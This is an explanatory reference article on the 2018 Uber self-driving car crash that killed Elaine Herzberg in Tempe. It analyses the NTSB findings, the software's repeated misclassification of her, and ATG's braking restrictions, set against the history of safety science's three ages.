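# The 2018 Uber self-driving car death in Tempe and its technical, human and organizational causes

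## What happened in Tempe, and what are the three ages of safety?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the division of the ride-hailing company Uber that built and tested the technology. Investigators later found faults in the car's software, the attention of the employee behind the wheel, and the way ATG managed safety. Technical, human and organizational faults like these all feature in the history of safety science, which researchers often divide into three "ages".

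### The crash

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90, a sport utility vehicle that ATG had fitted with its own automated driving system, the sensors and software that perform the whole driving task. The system was still under development and worked only on routes that ATG had mapped in advance, where it steered, changed lanes and stopped at traffic lights by itself. An ATG employee, called the safety driver, sat in the driver's seat and had to watch the road and take over when the software failed.

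The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Much of the account rests on data that ATG supplied. Investigators could compare the record of the car's motion with data from Volvo's modules, and the two agreed.

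That Sunday evening the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone in the car and on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop through downtown Tempe. ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The software had been in control for about 19 minutes as the car headed north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane. It was traveling at 45 mph, the speed limit and ATG's maximum test speed in the area. Herzberg was walking east from the median, where there was no crosswalk.

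The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Vasquez was looking down toward the bottom of the center console until about one second before impact. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 9:58 p.m. The car was traveling at 39 mph, having slowed from 45 mph mainly because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection.

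Herzberg died at the scene. Vasquez was unhurt. The first police officers arrived four minutes after the emergency call, and the NTSB judged the response timely. Its investigators inspected the Volvo's brakes, lights, suspension and tires and found no defect that could have contributed to the crash.

### The road and the pedestrian

Near the crash site, northbound Mill Avenue has two through lanes and a bicycle lane, and it widens to 51 feet because two left-turn lanes begin to form there. Herzberg had crossed the turn lanes and the left through lane, and was well over halfway across, when the car struck her in the right through lane.

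The road was dry and the street lighting was on. Six light poles stand within about 600 feet of the site, and five were working when the police arrived, including the nearest one on each side of the road. People soon disagreed about how well a driver could have seen Herzberg. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that Herzberg had come out of the shadows and that a human or an automated driver would have had difficulty avoiding the collision. Video from the car gives the same impression, since Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

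However, the video is a poor guide to how well a driver could see. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour in the following days could see considerably better than the camera had. On 22 March, a police officer in dark clothing stood at the edge of the median with a bicycle while a second officer drove the crashed Volvo toward the spot. The second officer could see the first from 637 feet away. The test was easier than the real situation because the car was moving at 5 mph and its driver presumably knew what to look for. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that darkness hid Herzberg. The NTSB also found that nothing blocked the line of sight from the driver's seat during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash.

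The median is about 71 feet wide. At the time, an X-shaped area of red brick across its landscaping looked like a footpath. Four signs on the median prohibited crossing and directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet north, at Curry Road, and the nearest to the south was 2,700 feet away. Two of the signs stood on the edge where Herzberg stepped into the road, but they faced the northbound traffic, so anyone walking east across the median would presumably have approached them from behind. No walkway led from the Curry Road crosswalk to the bricks, and the NTSB could not establish how Herzberg had reached the median. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that make walking difficult. It also added a second set of signs to the same posts so that people on the median can read the warning.

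Few people walked here, on a stretch that carried about 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day in June 2018, though a musical event nearby probably inflated the count. The ten-year crash history of the stretch listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries.

Herzberg was wearing a dark coat, blue jeans and white shoes. Her bicycle had no reflectors on its wheels, and its small headlight pointed across the road, away from the approaching car. Blood tests found no alcohol but did find methamphetamine, at a level the NTSB regarded as a strong indication of impairment, and an inactive residue of cannabis. The agency concluded that she had broken Arizona law by crossing where she did. The law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway.

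The NTSB could not determine why she walked in front of a car whose headlights she could have seen. It considered that she might have missed the car, misjudged its speed, or assumed that it would brake for her. It therefore concluded only that her behavior was "possibly" due to the effects of drugs. That caution seems right, since the level of a drug in someone's blood doesn't show what they saw or expected. The agency also noted that pedestrians, impaired or not, regularly cross outside crosswalks.

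### What an NTSB verdict is

The NTSB, created in 1967, is independent of the agencies that regulate transport. It investigates accidents on roads and railroads, in the air, at sea and in pipelines, and issues safety recommendations that it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, and the states regulate how people operate them on public roads.

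The NTSB does not assign fault or legal blame either. Its regulations describe an investigation as a fact-finding proceeding without opposing parties, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime in Tempe.

The NTSB identifies a "probable cause", which is the main cause of an accident, and "contributing factors", which are whatever else helped to bring it about. In November 2019, it named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed failings at ATG, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona as contributing factors. It also made six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and ATG.

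### The three ages

Accident investigators have not always examined a company's procedures or a state's oversight. Safety researchers commonly describe their field as having first studied machines, then also the people who operate them, and later the organizations around both.

The British psychologist James Reason set out one version of the three ages of safety in 1993. In the technical age, people responded to hazards with engineering or operational solutions. In the human error age, researchers concentrated on the mistakes of individuals, particularly operators at the "sharp end", who are present when things go wrong. In the sociotechnical age, researchers attribute accidents to complex interactions between the technical and human parts of a system. Reason described these ages as overlapping, so old concerns can persist after a new age begins.

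Reason had already made the case for looking beyond operators three years earlier, in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). He argued that engineers had protected high-risk technologies so thoroughly that a single fault could seldom cause a disaster. It now took several faults together, each necessary but none sufficient. He called many of these latent failures, meaning decisions by designers, managers or regulators whose bad effects lie dormant until some local event sets them off. Active failures, by contrast, are errors by pilots, train drivers or control-room staff that do harm immediately. On this account, the remaining problem lay in how organizations made their decisions, so neither another engineering fix nor the usual remedies of human factors specialists would solve it.

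One of Reason's examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The crew made the fatal oversight, but they were overworked and too few, and managers were pressing them to keep to a tight schedule. Reason also used an analysis of 180 reported events in the US nuclear industry, which had found 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52 percent of the causes, yet by his estimate operators had initiated only about 8 percent. That estimate matches the share of causes classed as failure to follow procedures. A stricter count might also attribute some cases of miscommunication or missing knowledge to operators, but most causes would still lie elsewhere.

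The other standard version comes from a 1998 chapter by the safety researchers Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden on management and culture as the third age of safety. They began with Hammurabi, the Babylonian king whose laws condemned a mason to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. Societies have thus long held people responsible for safety, but for most of history the rules on management only required managers to make certain provisions and did not cover how a company should manage those provisions.

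*Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the chronology that Hale and Hovden proposed. The first age ran from the nineteenth century to the Second World War, and its remedies were exclusively technical, such as safety valves to prevent explosions and guards on machines. In the second age, specialists combined the existing methods of risk analysis with human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act at work. A typical result was human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors in a given task. Interest in such methods grew during the 1980s.

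The third age followed in the 1990s, after the Zeebrugge sinking and two disasters in 1986, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The focus shifted to safety management and safety culture, the shared values, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organization handles risk. The typical remedy is a safety management system, a formal, organization-wide program of safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. The NTSB recommended that ATG finish putting one in place.

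The dates of the ages are much less settled than their order. Darby (2014), in *Right Flight*, reviews a book by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who starts the human age in March 1979, with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and has it last barely a decade. Other accounts date it back to the 1930s. Hollnagel's turning points are not quite consistent, either. He includes the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife among the accidents that forced attention onto organizations, although it happened two years before his human age begins.

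Later writers have proposed further ages. *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*, from Australia's radiation protection agency (ARPANSA), adds a "holistic" age after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. *Human Healthcare and Its Pharmacy Component from a Safety Point of View* includes a stage of "cognitive complexity" from 2015. Dennis Else counts five ages in a talk hosted by Safe Work Australia.

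A more important ambiguity is whether the ages describe what safety specialists studied or what caused accidents. Hale and Hovden were tracing the scientific study of safety. Hollnagel, as Darby quotes him, claims that in the first age the dominant threats came from the technology itself. What specialists studied can differ from what caused an accident. For example, an exhausted stoker and a negligent owner might have contributed to a boiler explosion in 1850 even if the only remedy anyone studied was a better valve.

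### Two views of AI accidents

The same ambiguity arises with AI. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), work on AI safety had until then focused largely on the internal technical components of AI systems, roughly as the study of safety did in its first age. The paper also cites an earlier argument by Raji and Dobbe that technical components alone cannot explain AI accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists organizational errors that contributed to past disasters and treats similar practices in AI development as hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm but have not yet done so. What a field chooses to study does not settle what causes its accidents, and there are two views on the causes.

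According to the progression view, accidents with a new technology have mainly technical causes at first, and only later mainly human or organizational ones. If this is correct, most AI accidents should for now come from faults in software and sensors.

The simultaneity view is that AI accidents have technical, human and organizational causes together from the start. If it is correct, even the earliest serious accidents should involve the system itself, the people who supervised it and the organization that deployed it.

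## Why did the software not recognize a pedestrian in its path?

Under both views, we would expect technical faults in a crash like the one in Tempe, and ATG's software had several. The sensors detected Herzberg and followed her for the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. The faults were in how the software classified her and predicted her path.

### From sensors to a motion plan

ATG's automated driving system worked in stages, each using the results of the one before. It began with three kinds of sensor. A single lidar unit on the roof measured the distance to objects in every direction by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and had a range of at least 328 feet. Eight radars did the same with radio waves and could reach 591 feet. Cameras helped identify objects and read traffic signs and lights. The NTSB's final report lists eleven cameras, while the agency's *Vehicle Automation Report*,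 released two weeks earlier, lists ten.

The software combined data from all the sensors, giving some sensors priority over others and newer observations priority over older ones. It tracked each object, calculated its speed and heading, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other", meaning unknown.

The software used an object's class to help determine its goal, meaning what something of that kind would typically do in that place. The goal of a vehicle in a travel lane, for example, would normally be to continue along the lane with the traffic. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the record of its earlier positions, to generate several possible paths. The car already had a motion plan based on the map of its route. If an object's predicted path crossed the car's, the software changed the plan by adjusting speed or steering.

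The software assigned no goal to an object in the class "other", so it treated the object as stationary and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their observed speed and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's tracking history.

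No sensor failed. The system reported no faults during the trip, and its last scheduled recalibration had taken place five days earlier. The lidar detected Herzberg 0.4 seconds after the radar did. At the car's speed, she would have been about 325 feet away by then, close to the limit of the lidar's stated range.

### The last 5.6 seconds

ATG gave investigators a playback of the sensor data, from which the NTSB compiled the timeline below. The first classification came from the radar and all the others from the lidar.

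| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left through lane |
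| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path |

The radar estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but the estimate seems not to have helped later. When the lidar detected her, the software treated her as a new object with no history and an unknown speed.

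For about four seconds, the switching between classes made no difference to what the car did. The software predicted either a stationary object in the next lane or a vehicle traveling along that lane. A car can pass either one without slowing down, so neither prediction required braking.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. That plan would have suited a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right, toward the space the car would have steered into. The maneuver was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later. The software then registered an emergency, and a rule called action suppression held back hard braking for a second. Her current position was now in the car's path, but the software had probably still not predicted that she would cross the road.

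The NTSB's preliminary findings of May 2018 gave a simpler sequence, in which the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and registered the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. In *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (2018), the technology writer Brad Templeton discussed these findings and guessed that the software had taken her for a cyclist riding along the road. The final timeline shows that it did so for part of the time. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the design of trustworthy self-driving vehicles, still repeats the preliminary sequence. That sequence suggests that the software was slow but steadily improving, since a bicycle is at least closer to the truth than an unknown object. In the final timeline, the classification changed back and forth, and the software lost its tracking history with every change.

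Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, relayed a report that Uber blamed the software that decides whether to avoid an object. The timeline suggests a problem at an earlier stage of processing, because the software predicted no conflict with Herzberg until 1.5 seconds before impact and so had little to decide. The rule closest to Meyer's description was to disregard unknown objects outside the car's path, but it applied only while she was classified as "other".

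### Why the software never classified her as a pedestrian

According to the NTSB, the software could not predict Herzberg's path correctly because it never classified her as a pedestrian, discarded her tracking history each time it changed her classification, and could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking.

Press reports conflated the classification with the goal. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* (2019) stated that the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) stated that ATG had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers.

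The NTSB's wording encouraged this reading. In one passage of its final report, the agency says that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. In its analysis, however, it says that the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them jaywalking as a possible goal. The rule about pedestrians away from crosswalks would also have been pointless if the software could not classify anyone there as a pedestrian. Templeton at first made the same mistake as the press, but after the NTSB's hearing in November 2019 he made what seems to be the right correction in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*.

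The misclassification is still largely unexplained. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. Templeton thinks the bicycle probably caused it. He points out that at long range, a lidar shows a person pushing a bicycle as a diffuse blob of dots, and that a camera should have a better chance of identifying what is there.

The largest gap in the public record is what the cameras contributed. The timeline attributes every classification to the radar or the lidar, yet the NTSB's analysis lists the cameras among the sensors that detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact. The recording from the driving system's own forward camera shows Herzberg only in about the last two seconds. The cameras may therefore have been little help before then, but this doesn't explain why the timeline includes no camera-based classification in those last two seconds.

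Outsiders had only the dashboard video that Uber released. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) tested several standard object recognition programs on it. The paper also cites a study by Intel, whose Mobileye system detected Herzberg one second before the crash. Tests on such dark footage give little evidence of what ATG's software could have detected.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes the crash as a failure to assign the pedestrian a single consistent class. It proposes turning such expectations into testable requirements, for instance that the software must classify an object correctly in at least four frames out of five. ATG's software would have failed this test, since it never classified Herzberg correctly. But consistency alone would not have helped her, because if the software had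 classified her as a vehicle throughout, it would presumably have kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane.

### What her tracking history would have shown

Templeton calls the loss of tracking history the real technical error. He argues that self-driving software misclassifies objects all the time but can normally cope because it tracks an object's movement without knowing exactly what the object is. ATG's software discarded an object's tracking history each time it changed the object's classification.

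This reference's own rough calculation, based on the NTSB's measurements, supports him up to a point. At the crash site the northbound road is 51 feet wide, including two through lanes of 13.6 feet each and a 4-foot bicycle lane. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds.

- The left through lane begins 51 − (2 × 13.6) − 4 = 19.8 feet from the median curb.
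- Herzberg therefore walked about 9.8 feet in 1.7 seconds, or roughly 5.8 feet per second, a brisk walk.
- At that pace she would need about 2.4 seconds to cross the 13.6 feet of the left through lane.
- She would then enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact.

The software first recorded her partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds. The calculation matches this more closely than the precision of the measurements justifies. If she had started 9 or 11 feet from the curb instead of 10, the result would be about 1.8 or 1.3 seconds, and the calculation ignores the length of the bicycle. The damage to the Volvo provides one independent check. If she had kept the same pace, she would have been about 9 feet into the car's lane at impact, slightly to the right of its center, and the damage was slightly offset toward the passenger side.

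The software could thus have predicted the conflict 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was still 243 feet away, by extending a straight line through two of her positions, without knowing what she was. This conclusion benefits from hindsight, since people who walk toward a lane of traffic often stop at its edge, and a car that projected every brief movement forward in a straight line would brake for many of them. That is a good reason to consider an object's goal as well as its history, but not to discard the history.

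### The missing goal of crossing

The NTSB includes the missing goal among its three reasons, but Templeton replies that it played no role because the rule concerned pedestrians and the software never classified Herzberg as one. Based on the recorded facts, he is correct about that rule. But goals mattered in another way, which weakens his argument that the lost history was the main reason.

The NTSB's table lists only changes, so each entry holds until the next one, and the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle continuously from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. By the end of that period, it had about a second of tracking history. She walked about 6 feet across the road in that time, at the pace calculated above, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the left through lane.

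She was crossing the car's path at nearly a right angle, so nothing in her movement suggested that she would move with the traffic. The software more likely predicted this because it assigned that goal to a bicycle in a travel lane. The NTSB's technical report hints at the same problem when it says that the software did not correctly predict her goal as a jaywalking pedestrian "or a cyclist".

This is an inference, and the agency warns that path prediction relied on many factors that the table leaves out. If the inference is right, keeping the object's history each time its classification changed might not have been enough. The software might also have needed to give that history more weight, or to allow that a bicycle might cross the road.

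### ATG's changes and its simulation

After the crash, ATG changed both rules so that the software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who wasn't at a crosswalk. ATG also changed how the software combined sensor data, but the public documents don't describe the change.

When NTSB investigators asked what difference the changes would have made, ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, the new version detected Herzberg and classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 meters (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and avoided the crash.

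The result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. ATG ran the simulation itself, and the NTSB reports the outcome as the company's statement. ATG's engineers also had six months to improve the software, and they already knew about its most famous failure. A fairer test would have used crossings they had not studied.

The simulation also can't show which change made the difference. The September software included new rules on path prediction and braking, as well as other changes that the NTSB doesn't list. One of these changes must have affected classification, because neither keeping an object's history nor adding a goal would obviously make the software reclassify a "vehicle" as a pedestrian. Because the new software classified Herzberg correctly, the simulation didn't test what would have happened if it had kept misclassifying her, as the software did in Tempe, but had also kept her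 location history. The rule on tracking history matters most when the software keeps misclassifying an object.

If ATG's account is accurate, the sensor data contained enough information to identify a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, so the original misclassification was a failure of the software rather than the sensors.

### Learned models and written rules

Driving software generally combines components that engineers write as explicit rules with components they train on large numbers of examples. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes components ranging from neural networks, which are trained models, that detect objects and predict their movement to programmed software that makes decisions. A trained model can be hard to explain, even for the people who built it, because nobody wrote down the steps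 by which it reaches a result.

The discarded history, the treatment of unknown objects and the missing goal of crossing all look like rules that programmers wrote rather than behavior the software learned. Some legal scholars had argued that judges and juries would be unable to understand crashes caused by software that learns by trial and error. In Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020), the legal scholar Alexander Lemann replied that the errors in Tempe were simple programming decisions by ordinary people, which he considered obviously negligent in retrospect.

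His argument is persuasive about the rules, which an engineer could have found by reading the design, but it doesn't cover the classification. The NTSB says that developing automated driving systems relies on machine learning, but it doesn't say which parts of ATG's system did. Given common practice, a trained model probably assigned the classes. If so, the public record doesn't show what examples ATG trained it on, whether they included people pushing bicycles at night, how confident the model was in each class, or why its classification changed so often. The record also doesn't show where the goals came from, which could have been a written list or a model that had learned how road users typically behave.

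Wan and colleagues use the Tempe crash to show how hard it is to find the root cause of such a failure. The sensors detected Herzberg, and the car followed its motion plan, so neither detection nor control was at fault. But the prediction component could have been wrong because of its own error or because it received the wrong object class. Either way, the planning component might not have been able to handle jaywalkers.

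To find which component caused a collision, the researchers rerun the drive in a simulator and replace the output of one component at a time with the correct answer. If the collision disappears, that component is the likely cause. On real bugs in open-source driving software, the method identified the responsible component every time. With faults that the researchers had inserted themselves, it also traced the failure to a single faulty message between components in over 98 percent of cases.

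Applying the method to Tempe would require ATG's software, and even then it might not identify a single cause. Perfect classification might have prevented the crash, and so might perfect prediction despite a wrong classification. If both are true, each error was a cause in the ordinary sense that the crash would not have happened without it, and the method could not show which error mattered more.

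The rules written into the software also fit Reason's description of a latent failure. Discarding an object's history did no harm on drives when no misclassified object crossed the car's path. It was both a technical fault and a choice by the software's designers, so the technical and human causes of this crash are hard to separate even before considering the safety driver.

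## Why did the car not brake in time?

ATG's software misclassified Herzberg for more than four seconds before it registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was traveling at 43.2 mph, and two systems could still have braked for her but did not: ATG's software and Volvo's automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes by itself when a collision is imminent.

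News reports often said the car did not brake in time because Uber had disabled emergency braking. Uber had made two separate decisions, both of which appear in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018. ATG had restricted hard braking by its own software to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", and it had arranged for Volvo's safety functions to switch off whenever ATG's software was driving.

Fortune (2018) merged the two restrictions, giving erratic behavior as the reason for switching off Volvo's braking. The Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* attributes the emergency decision to Volvo's system, but that system was off and ATG's software made the decision. ATG had a different reason for each restriction, and each would have needed a different remedy.

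### ATG's braking rules

ATG's software could brake fairly hard, with a maximum deceleration of 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road, so the software could use about three-quarters of the available braking.

A second limit applied to jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. Stamping on the brake pedal, for example, produces high jerk. ATG capped jerk at 5 meters per second cubed (m/s³), so deceleration could increase by at most 5 m/s² every second. The software therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach its braking limit.

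ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit. According to the NTSB, the software withheld its planned braking in an emergency for the one second of action suppression. This gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over.

If the hazard remained after one second and the driver had not taken over, the software checked whether braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

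These rules allowed less braking than they seem to, because the software would never brake hard for a real danger that did not change. An emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and a car at 43 mph travels about 19 meters in a second. The collision could become avoidable only if the hazard eased during that second, for example because the pedestrian stopped or the software corrected a mistake.

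In Tempe, action suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software then sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.18 seconds later, which switched the software off. Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had begun.

Vasquez received an alert a second after action suppression started. IEEE Spectrum reported that the software alerted her and handed back control when suppression started, which puts the alert a second too early. The preliminary report was also slightly wrong, since it stated that the system was not designed to alert the driver.

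### The problem of false alarms

ATG told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that did not exist. Without the delay, the car might have made unnecessary extreme maneuvers.

Brad Templeton explains in *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* that sudden hard braking can injure people who aren't wearing seatbelts or are holding hot drinks or laptops, and that the car behind may not stop in time. A car that did this even a few times a day would be frightening and dangerous to ride in. Mild braking in error does little harm, so it can make sense to require more certainty before braking hard.

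ATG's crash record gives some support to the worry about rear-end crashes. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. However, the NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed hard braking, so they may only reflect how often cars are hit from behind in city traffic.

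False alarms are a reason to set a high threshold for braking, but not necessarily to wait a second regardless of distance. Templeton argues that false alarms become rare once an object is very close, so the software should have braked hard when it was fairly sure somebody was in front of the car and left only the doubtful cases to the safety driver. He also thinks it was acceptable to rely on a safety driver for hard braking, but odd not to warn that driver with a sound, a flash of light or a gentle jab of the brakes.

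The NTSB partly accepted ATG's reasoning. It thought that briefly suppressing a maneuver might be technically reasonable, because a system under development can be expected to make errors. But it objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking to soften a crash. False alarms are a weaker justification for that rule, since by the time the rule applied, the software had already spent a second checking whether the hazard was real.

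### How much room the car needed

The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of what the brakes could have done. When the software registered the emergency, the car was traveling at 43.2 mph (19.3 meters per second) and was about 22.3 meters (73 feet) from the point of impact. It covered nearly 19 meters of that distance during the second of action suppression and about 3.5 meters in the remaining 0.2 seconds.

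A car that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* from a speed *v* stops after a distance of *v*² / (2*a*). After a shorter distance *d*, the square of its speed is *v*² − 2*ad*.

- **Full braking.** At 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², the stopping distance is 19.3² / (2 × 9.0) = 20.7 meters. The car would have stopped about 1.6 meters short of Herzberg.
- **ATG's braking limit, reached at once.** At 7 m/s², the car needs 26.6 meters to stop. After 22.3 meters, the square of its speed is 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 60, which gives 7.8 meters per second, or about 17 mph.
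- **ATG's braking limit with the original jerk limit.** Deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³, so after *t* seconds the car has lost 2.5*t*² meters per second. It reaches Herzberg after 1.24 seconds, having lost only 3.8 meters per second, and hits her at about 35 mph.
- **ATG's braking limit with the later jerk limit.** ATG subsequently raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The car then reaches 7 m/s² after 0.35 seconds and 6.6 meters, brakes at that rate for the remaining 15.7 meters, and hits her at about 23 mph.

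The last column of the table compares the energy of each impact with that of the actual crash. Energy is proportional to the square of the speed.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact | Share of actual impact energy |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking at 0.92 g | 0 mph | None |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph | About 20% |
| 7 m/s² with jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 23 mph | About 35% |
| 7 m/s² with jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | About 80% |
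| What happened | 39 mph | 100% |

Among other simplifications, the calculation for full braking assumes that the brakes respond instantly. With a delay of only 0.1 seconds, the car would travel 1.9 meters before braking, which is more than the whole margin, and would hit Herzberg at about 5 mph. It is therefore safer to conclude that full braking would have either just prevented the collision or come close to preventing it.

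The calculation also does not account for the car already slowing at roughly 1 m/s² for its right turn. If the software had increased the deceleration from that level, the impact speed under the original jerk limit would have been about 31 mph instead of 35.

Finally, the calculation treats Herzberg as standing still, but she was walking at about 5.8 feet per second. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have reached the point of impact about 0.4 seconds later than it did. She would have moved another 2.6 feet in that time, which might not have been enough to get clear.

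Two estimates from 2018 differ from these figures. In one, Templeton calculated that an emergency stop would have ended with the car barely touching Herzberg or inches away from her. He assumed a speed of 38 mph, which is too low, and his stopping distance of 22 meters implies braking of only about 6.6 m/s². These two errors roughly cancel, so his answer is close to the result for full braking.

Humphreys, a researcher quoted by the Radionavigation Lab, estimated that braking for 1.3 seconds would have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph. But because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, it would still have been almost 5 meters from Herzberg after 1.3 seconds. If it had kept braking at the same rate, it would have reached her at about 16 mph.

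### Which limit mattered

The one-second delay and the rule against softening a crash were each enough to prevent useful braking. If ATG had removed only the delay, the software would have calculated that it could not prevent the collision within its limits and still responded with an alert and a gradual slowdown. If ATG had removed only the rule against softening a crash, hard braking would have started 0.2 seconds before impact. By then, even full braking at 0.92 g could have reduced the speed only to about 36 mph.

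Without either rule, the jerk limit would have been the main obstacle to braking in time. It receives much less attention than action suppression, but it accounts for the difference between an impact at 35 mph and one at 17 mph. The deceleration limit of 7 m/s² would have made no difference, because the car's deceleration would have reached only 6.2 m/s² by the time of the collision.

The jerk limit also made the software more likely to classify a situation as an emergency. Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle in the road at 44.6 mph, its speed about 2.5 seconds before the Tempe crash. If it braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it could stop in about 28 meters. With the original jerk limit, it would need about 42 meters.

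About 2.2 seconds before the collision, the car was 42 meters from the point of impact. If the software had recognized the danger two seconds before impact, it would probably still have been too late to stop the car within its braking limits, so it would have registered an emergency and waited one second. Full braking, however, could have stopped the car with room to spare.

An earlier alert might have helped a little. Templeton guessed that a driver would need at least half a second to react. If the alert had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact and full braking had begun half a second later, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 27 mph. With a reaction time of one second, the earlier alert would have made almost no difference.

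### Why Volvo's systems were off

The XC90 came with Volvo's collision avoidance system, City Safety, which warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The version on this car could detect pedestrians and bicyclists. It worked normally when a person was driving, but ATG had used access provided by Volvo to make it switch off automatically when ATG's software took control.

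Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. First, Volvo's radars and ATG's used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Second, the car's brake module was not designed to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent braking commands.

These were real engineering problems, and Templeton believed that other developers also disabled the built-in systems of their test cars. But only the radar problem was a reason to switch off Volvo's warning as well as its braking, because a warning sends no command to the brakes. Both problems were solvable. By the time ATG resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked out with Volvo when each system should take priority.

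### Would Volvo's system have prevented the crash?

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the videos of the crash. In each one she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated system detected from 50 meters away that she was on a collision course. According to the NTSB, it would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before.

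When the driver did not respond, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations by slowing enough for her to walk out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

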